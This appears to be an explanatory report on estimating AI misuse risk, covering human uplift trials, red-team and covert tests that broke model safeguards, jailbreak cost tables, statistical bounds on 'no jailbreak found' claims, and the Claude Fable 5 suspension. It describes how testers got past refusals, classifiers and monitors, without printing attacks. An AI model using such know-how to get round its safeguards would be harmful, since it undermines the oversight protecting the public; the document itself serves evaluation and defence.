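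The results for individual tasks were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But they struggled with DNA assembly, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

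Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance and ran it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. I think the two results together suggest a small benefit that the trial could not estimate precisely.

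### What a null result shows

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that g is zero. The upper end of Active Site's interval, 2.62 times the control group's rate, would mean a success rate of about 17% with AI, a gain of 11 percentage points. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

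The result rules out a very large effect for these participants and models. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, as it did in AISI's writing task, the success rate would have risen from a baseline of 6.6% to about 25%, or 19 people out of 77, but only four succeeded. Mid-2025 models very probably helped novices in the laboratory less than they helped AISI's protocol writers.

The result also surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The trial therefore corrected expert opinion about AI's effect and also about the success rate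 without AI, which had previously been guesswork.

The eight-week time limit makes the result harder to interpret. By the end, 144 of the 153 participants had not completed the core tasks, although some had dropped out earlier. Their completion times are censored, meaning nobody knows how long they would have needed or whether they would ever have succeeded. AI users were further along in most of the steps, so a longer trial might have shown a difference in completion, but it might also have shown both groups getting stuck at the same place.

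### Why written and hands-on results differ

In a written trial, the model can write most of the text that the participant has to produce. Zhang and colleagues found signs that the AI group's answers often contained text written by the model. Written trials therefore partly test the model's own capability. This applies less to laboratory trials, because participants still have to handle the cells themselves.

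Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users became less convinced over time that the models were helping them. Novices may also fail to notice a mistake in the model's advice. A wrong DNA sequence can ruin an experiment, even though it might lower a written protocol's score by only a few points.

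Another possible explanation is that participants did not know how to use the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. More use alone would probably not have made participants more successful, though better training in how to use the models might have.

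The two results are compatible because they measure different parts of an attempt. A much better plan may raise the overall chance of success only slightly if laboratory work is the main obstacle, but it could matter a lot to an actor who already has a skilled technician and no plan.

### Trials by AI developers

Most developer trials measure how much AI helps people with planning. Gupta and colleagues compare several earlier trials. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, found no significant effect in a trial with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 in a trial with 100 people. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group and people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, but each condition had only eight to ten people. The benefit seems to have grown as models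 improved, although the trials used different tasks and scoring.

The Amazon trial was much larger, with 527 participants. It tested an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. One group used only the internet, a second used the model from the start, and a third made plans with the internet and returned later to revise them with the model. With these groups, the trial could measure how much the model helps people write a new plan separately from how much it helps them improve an existing one.

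Amazon counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for new plans and for revisions. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that uplift no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

Amazon's threshold is demanding. An attacker needs help with only one kind of planning, so a model could fall short of the threshold and still be useful to some attackers. For example, the model improved some operational parts of revised chemical plans. The scores also depend on experts' guesses about plans nobody carried out. For the AI-assisted biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while experts on terrorism and security put it at 25%.

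Anthropic's trials use more highly trained people but far fewer of them. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the internet group, according to Anthropic. No participant produced a complete protocol.

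The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, worse than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group that used the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group had four days rather than three to complete its 16 hours, and the extra day or chance could explain the difference. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it.

Anthropic measures uplift relative to tools available in 2023. This fixed baseline captures the combined effect of successive releases, but not how much a new model adds to what people could already do with a competitor's model in 2026.

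Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reported significant uplift, but the control group of three was very small. In another exercise, teams of one biologist and one AI expert planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist.

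When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The results suggest that generalists with these models can do about as well as specialists with them. But every team in both exercises had AI, so the results don't show how large the gap would have been without it.

### Limits for estimating misuse

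Trials take much longer than the time between model releases. Active Site finished collecting data for its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and required four people's dedicated work for over a year. For the models of late 2026, its result is better evidence about the baseline than about g.

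The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster benchmark tests still predict how much AI helps people. That schedule could work for hosted models, but a warning would come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Developers may also skip trials for some releases. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. Outsiders then have to rely on results from an earlier model.

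Participants also differ from attackers in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. Active Site paid its participants and barred them from studying the tasks outside the laboratory or asking other people for help. A determined attacker could study, get help and keep trying for years. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants worked on separate, sometimes simplified tasks, so even those who completed all three had not carried out a whole project.

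Few trials cover experts or organised groups. Gupta and colleagues exclude experts partly because experts can already plan attacks without AI. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model creates new threats among novices, but it leaves out people who have only some of the necessary skills. If AI raised a capable team's chance of success from 20% to 40%, g would be 20 percentage points. If it raised a novice's chance from 0.1% to 1%, g would be 0.9 percentage points, despite the tenfold increase. The total risk also depends on A, because there may be many more novices than capable teams.

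The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define. Anthropic's small trials are a start, though their participants had no background in weapons or defence.

None of these trials measures hacking, and the cyber results in the previous section came from models working alone. A trial could assign people at random to attack a test network with or without a model. What the person contributes may matter less in hacking than in biology, because a model that can carry out a whole attack leaves its user little to do. A control group would still be necessary to measure what people can do without the model.

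## Tests of how hard safeguards are to break

Capability tests and trials with human users estimate g, the help an actor gets from a model without safeguards. Estimating b, the chance that an actor gets past the safeguards, requires attacking them. Developers, governments and non-profits do this before or soon after a release. They report the results as hours of expert work, money, the share of harmful requests the model answers, or the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

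The units used in these tests cannot be converted into one another. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know what access the testers had, how skilled they were and what they counted as a success.

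### Hours of expert work

AISI records how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the attack must reliably extract forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

In its best-known comparison, AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first system's safeguards took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes the longer time to extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert. But it does not name the two systems, so the 40-fold difference could reflect one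 developer's progress or a gap between two developers.

How hard safeguards are to break depends heavily on the system and topic, and also on the type of access. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others withstood attacks by specialists for many hours. Even on a single model, safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, partly because some classifiers cover only one topic. Customers who can train a hosted model further, or who use an interface without some of the safeguards, may find weaknesses that ordinary users cannot reach, and downloaded models are even harder to protect. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its robustness. In data from a public attack competition, ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

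For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix because the version it was given had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers. That result is evidence that OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but it is little help in estimating how long a new one would take to find.

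AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each round, often within hours. According to OpenAI, AISI could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges answers, see the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, so they would probably need longer, but nobody has published an estimate of how much longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch. AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

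Privileged access of this kind is now fairly normal for government testers. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave similar access to four private red-teaming organisations, which tested the safeguards for over a month. These organisations used a lower threshold for a universal jailbreak than AISI did. An attack initially qualified if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried the promising ones on longer tasks.

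### Covert tests with ordinary access

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators then tried to get each platform to produce a usable plan.

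All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards triggered refusals, deleted information or account suspensions, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. It found that the information was not new, but that the platforms had combined it within hours rather than weeks or months.

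GAO's investigators had about the same access as a real attacker, so their results are useful evidence about b. They are less useful for comparing platforms, because GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios and warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The threshold was also a single viable plan, so the 12 hours are not comparable with the time AISI takes to find an attack that works across a whole set of requests. GAO did not ask a second group to write the same plans without AI, so the "weeks or months" are an estimate and not a measured P0.

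### Money

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tested four models under the same conditions and put a price on breaking each one (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team ran 1,500 attacks against each model, 1,000 drawn at random from a pool of more than 100 million and 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer. The full test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five topics: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. To save money, the team used the full set only for attacks that had done well on smaller samples. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one topic.

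| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. The dollar amounts are much less certain. For Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, which is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably costs $206, or $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in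 full instead of screening out the weak ones. The order of the models is the same under each method.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the model. They leave out the labour of building FAR.AI's software, so they apply only to an attacker who already has it. But FAR.AI deliberately excluded some more powerful kinds of attack, so a capable attacker might find one that works where its search could not.

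The automated grader also missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes, according to a human check of 600 answers. In biology, it missed 33% of successes. At that rate, an attack that extracted a harmful answer to every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. These errors may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the two weak ones. They can't fully explain it, because the same test found ten for biology in the older Grok 4.3. Still, the failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of strong safeguards in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

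### Share of requests answered or blocked

The easiest test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers, but the result is nearly useless for estimating what happens when someone tries to get around the model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues ran this test without any jailbreak, sending each request ten times and counting it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen. Although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score, 249 of the 1,500 attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

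MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, grades a system on ordinary harmful requests, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports how far the grade falls, which it calls the Resilience Gap. Because the attacks are public, a developer could close the gap by blocking only those attacks, leaving the system vulnerable to new ones.

Developers can also report recall, the share of dangerous examples that a monitor catches. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in difficult test sets. If every miss were independent, the chance of getting ten cyber requests in a row past this system would be 0.194 to the tenth power, about one in 13 million. OpenAI similarly argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a separate jailbreak for each one would make the attack much harder.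 This argument fails against a universal jailbreak because the misses are no longer independent, and whatever gets the first request through is likely to get the next ones through as well.

A safeguard's recall (the share of dangerous requests it blocks) has to be read together with its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks), because a system that blocks everything has perfect recall. Dangerous requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect many more innocent users than attackers. If ten requests in a million are dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most ten dangerous ones.

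This gives developers a strong reason to loosen their safeguards, and the published numbers show some of the trade-off. OpenAI tested how its models respond to biology requests before any classifier acts. GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals on 69.6% of the harmless requests, GPT-5.5 on 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 98.9%. Across the same models, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 96.1% to 95.8% and then 94.3%. Readers need both sets of numbers to see that the large improvement on harmless requests came with a small decline in safety on dangerous ones.

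Anthropic accepts more false alarms in cybersecurity, where it says Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. FAR.AI's price for Claude Fable 5 likewise applies to a particular level of strictness. In July, all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests were rejected before Fable 5 began to answer. Weeks later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The July result may still hold, but somebody would have to repeat the test to find out.

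Few tests measure both how often a model helps with malicious requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, designed its FORTRESS benchmark to measure both. GovAI recommends that all developers report false-alarm rates on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found them in both. GAO got an attack plan from Claude that spring, while FAR.AI found nothing in Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. These results don't contradict each other because the tests differed.

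| Test | Access | Skill | Threshold for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed systems, AISI | Partnership with developers | Expert | Accurate forbidden answers across biology requests | 10 minutes and over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, reported by OpenAI | Version supplied before launch | Expert | Forbidden answers across the cyber queries supplied | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, reported by OpenAI | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and classifier labels | Expert | Universal jailbreak for cyber requests | Found in every round, often within hours |
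| Four models, Timm and colleagues | Customer interface and FAR.AI's own software | Random search, and one experienced red-teamer | 75% of the requests in one topic | Under $300 for two models, none found below about $14,000 for two |
| Four platforms, GAO | Covert use of public platforms | Investigators using common techniques | One viable attack plan | Under 12 hours each |

AISI's experts had a view of the safeguards that FAR.AI lacked and could adapt to what they saw, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI had also patched the jailbreaks AISI reported before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that common attacks on this model fail but skilled people can still find new ones that work. FAR.AI's result is therefore informative about the novice in the decomposition, who tries whatever is available online, and AISI's about the well-resourced team. However,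 AISI's access makes the model look easier to break than it would be for a real team.

People sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, and it reports in its card for Fable 5.1 that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". That statement leaves open how many less severe ones exist.

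### What "no universal jailbreak found" is worth

System cards often report that testers worked for some number of hours and found no universal jailbreak. A simple model shows how much safety this implies. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

P(none in T hours) = e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding something. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

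λ ≤ 3/T

Suppose testers spend 2,000 hours trying to break a model and find no universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate of discovery is then 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per hour, which is one universal jailbreak per 667 hours. At that rate, people who put in another 1,000 hours between them would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, so the result does not show that breaking the model takes more than 2,000 hours. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero, and the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

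FAR.AI's $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning, applied to attacks instead of hours. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, up to 0.3% of the pool could still work, which is over 300,000 attacks in a pool of more than 100 million. The bound is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, from Claude Fable 5 on cyber to Grok 4.5 on biology, so it mostly reflects how much FAR.AI searched. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but their formula gives an average. If the true success rate were at the bound, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of that amount or less.

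Under the same model, a single success gives only a very rough estimate of the average time needed to find a jailbreak. If testers find their first jailbreak after six hours, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 1.6 hours to 237 hours. AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours is only slightly stronger evidence, because if the two systems had been equally hard to break, chance alone would produce a gap of 40-fold or more about 5% of the time. The stronger reason to think the systems differ is that the first was broken with a publicly known attack and the second was not.

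The model assumes a constant rate, which real testing violates in several ways, most importantly because testers differ in skill. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the attacks that FAR.AI drew at random were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those that its red-teamer specified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An hour of expert work is therefore not equivalent to an hour of novice work. If only 200 of the 2,000 hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the bound for them would be 3/200, or one jailbreak per 67 hours, which is ten times higher than the bound calculated from all 2,000 hours.

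Hours spent on the same methods are not independent either. If ten testers use techniques they learned from one another, the last few hundred hours add little evidence, and almost none about methods that nobody on the team knows. A jailbreak that takes a day to develop also cannot appear in the first hour, so the rate of discovery may start near zero and rise as testers learn how the safeguards behave. In that case, two thousand people who each try for an hour are much less dangerous than one person who tries for 2,000 hours, although the formula gives the same result for both.

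The safeguards may also change during the campaign. If the developer made a major update after 1,500 hours, testers spent only the last 500 hours on the version that customers get, and the bound for that version is one per 167 hours. The earlier testing still helped, since the developer presumably fixed the problems it revealed, but those hours cannot count toward T. For these reasons, a claim of "2,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" is hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes who the testers were, what they tried and which version they attacked.

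### From small tests to millions of queries

Another problem is scale, because testers may send a model thousands of queries before release, while users send millions afterward. Zero failures in 3,000 test queries puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 1,000 failures. Developers would like a better forecast without having to run a million tests.

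*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, presents a method for estimating each test query's elicitation probability, p, instead of counting failures. p is the chance that the model gives the forbidden answer when asked that exact question. Two queries may both receive a safe answer in the test even though one has a p of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. For a specific forbidden text, researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that text. For a broader kind of behaviour, they can estimate p by asking the same question many times.

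They then look at the queries with the highest p. To make the pattern easier to extrapolate, they convert each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line:

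ln S ≈ c − k × score

The researchers fit c and k to the highest-scoring test queries. In a larger set of n queries, the worst one should lie roughly where S = 1/n, so they extend the line to that point and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 test queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a forbidden answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The straight line then implies that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.6, where p is the worst query's chance of producing a forbidden answer.

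| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a forbidden answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8.3% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 22% |

A model that never failed in the test would have at least one query in a million that works about a fifth of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the fitted line. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.6, that query would work 42% of the time. Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and found that it could predict failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used for the forecast.

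The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. This is reasonable for accidental failures in everyday use but much less so for misuse, because attackers search for queries that work and share them, so one person's discovery can change what thousands of others ask. The method could still help estimate misuse risk if the test queries came from a realistic attacking process, but it would then forecast only the results of using that process on a larger scale.

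OpenAI uses a simpler approach to forecast more common failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past user conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviours. These forecasts cover what the model writes before other safeguards act, mostly for users who are not attacking it, so they do not replace red-teaming.

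### The case for reporting results with and without safeguards

A released model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or its safeguards may have stopped it. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should therefore publish results from tests without safeguards, to show what the model can do, and from tests with safeguards under attack, to show how much of that ability an attacker could reach.

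A single score can mislead about misuse risk, as Anthropic's June 2026 models show. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing attack code. Claude Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, did about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect hacking requests and hand them to that older model. Fable 5's scores alone would hide the new generation's progress in hacking, and Mythos 5's alone would overstate what an ordinary customer could do. The difference between the two models' scores measures how much hacking capability an attacker could gain by breaking Fable 5's classifiers.

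For some of the most capable models, results without safeguards are easier to find than results with them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance in public use, because the researchers switched off the cyber safeguards. The two models' success on the Zero Energy network is strong evidence about g, but it does not indicate how often customers would succeed if they had to get past the safeguards.

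A score for plain requests with the safeguards on only reflects users who make no effort to get around them. The most informative test is to attack the safeguards and then measure what the model can still do. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks, then ran the best universal one it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks.

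| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely weakened the model, so an attacker who got through would keep almost all of g. In the third row, the blocking system stopped most of the attack even before OpenAI had adapted to it. The final 0% is the least useful result for predicting what will happen next, because it applies to an attack OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's experts kept finding others using their own methods.

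Developers can legitimately leave out some details. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the full version could help attackers, and FAR.AI gives its unredacted results only to governments, developers and established researchers on request. But a developer can publish the number of hours, the testers' access and skill, the threshold for success and the score in each condition without revealing how any attack works. GovAI also proposes that developers report these results for each major way of using a model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms or customers.

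## How long safeguards last after launch

Tests before launch estimate b, the chance of getting past the safeguards, at the time of testing, but b changes once the public has the model. One way to track this change is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live after a diagnosis or how long machines run before they break down.

A survival time needs a starting point, here usually the release date, and a clearly defined event that ends it. People who say that a model's safeguards "lasted two days" often leave the event undefined, and at least five are easy to mix up:

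- the first public claim, when someone announces that they have broken the model
- the first confirmed narrow jailbreak, when the developer or another tester verifies that a technique unlocks one kind of blocked help
- the first universal jailbreak
- the first malicious use, when someone uses a jailbreak to try to cause harm
- the fix, when the developer blocks the technique

These events can happen in a different order. Testers can find a universal jailbreak before launch, and a criminal can use one that nobody has announced.

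Commentary on the summer 2026 launches often conflated separate events. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "within days", but did not say whether anyone had confirmed it or how much it unlocked. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, described AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 as "the same pattern that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline". But AISI found those jailbreaks before launch, using access that real attackers lack, whereas the Fable 5 finding came after launch and was narrow, according to Anthropic.

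### Censored observations

If a model's safeguards are still unbroken when observation stops, we know only the minimum time they last. Such observations are called censored, as were those of most participants in the Active Site trial. Leaving out censored cases makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because only the failures remain. Suppose one model's safeguards break after 30 days, while those of two others are still unbroken after 60 and 90 days. If all three have the same constant failure rate, the best estimate is one failure per 180 days of observation, whereas counting only the broken model would give one per 30 days.

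This method assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to the risk of failure, as when a patient leaves a study to take a job in another city. If a developer withdraws a model because its safeguards seem to be failing, the assumption is wrong, and the observed time may make the safeguards look stronger than they were. The dates can also be vague, because a company may announce that it has confirmed a jailbreak without saying when the finder first got it to work.

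### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day it gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

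Within 48 hours of Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek he had got past only the model's conversational refusals, not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It also said some of the answers he posted did not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

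Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy personally alerted the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government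 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

| Event | Evidence | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Public claim | Pliny's disputed posts | Under 2 days |
| Confirmed narrow jailbreak | Amazon's technique, which the government knew of by 12 June | About 3 days at most |
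| Universal jailbreak | Anthropic knew of none on 30 June | More than 21 days |
| Malicious use | Anthropic's review of recent use, soon after launch, found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content | Not known |
| Fix for Amazon's technique | New classifier, announced on 30 June | 21 days |

The "time to failure" was under two days, about three days, or not yet reached on 30 June, depending on which event counts as failure. The 21 days without a universal jailbreak are weak evidence, because the public could use the model for only about three of them. By the same 3/T rule as for testing hours, 21 days of public use would put the upper bound at one universal jailbreak a week. Three days put it at one a day, so the public's failure to find one rules out only rates higher than that. The thousands of hours of testing before launch are much better evidence.

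The withdrawal was also related to the risk of failure. The government acted because someone had found a weakness, and it stopped the public search when other people were most likely to follow up on the first claims.

### Whether Amazon's finding was a failure

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's technique worked but disputed its importance. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, a buffer it calls a safety margin. In its terms, a minor jailbreak unlocks something inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Anyone who accepts that classification would change the three-day event in the table to "not yet reached" as well.

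Its main evidence came from weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. In terms of the decomposition, Amazon had shown that b was above zero for this kind of request, but an attacker would have gained little because P0 already included help from those other models.

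This argument is strong for the examples in Amazon's report but weaker for the technique itself, since Amazon's researchers might have got more from Fable 5 if they had tested it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos class, but it ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

The government has published little about its reasons. The directive cited national security authorities without giving details, and Anthropic says that by 12 June officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped that Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would then return to general release. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say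 No* (Park, 2026) relays Wired's reporting that officials wanted the model to resist every jailbreak, a standard that security experts consider impossible. Gerke's German article *Sperre von Fable 5* reports that US authorities also gave espionage as a reason.

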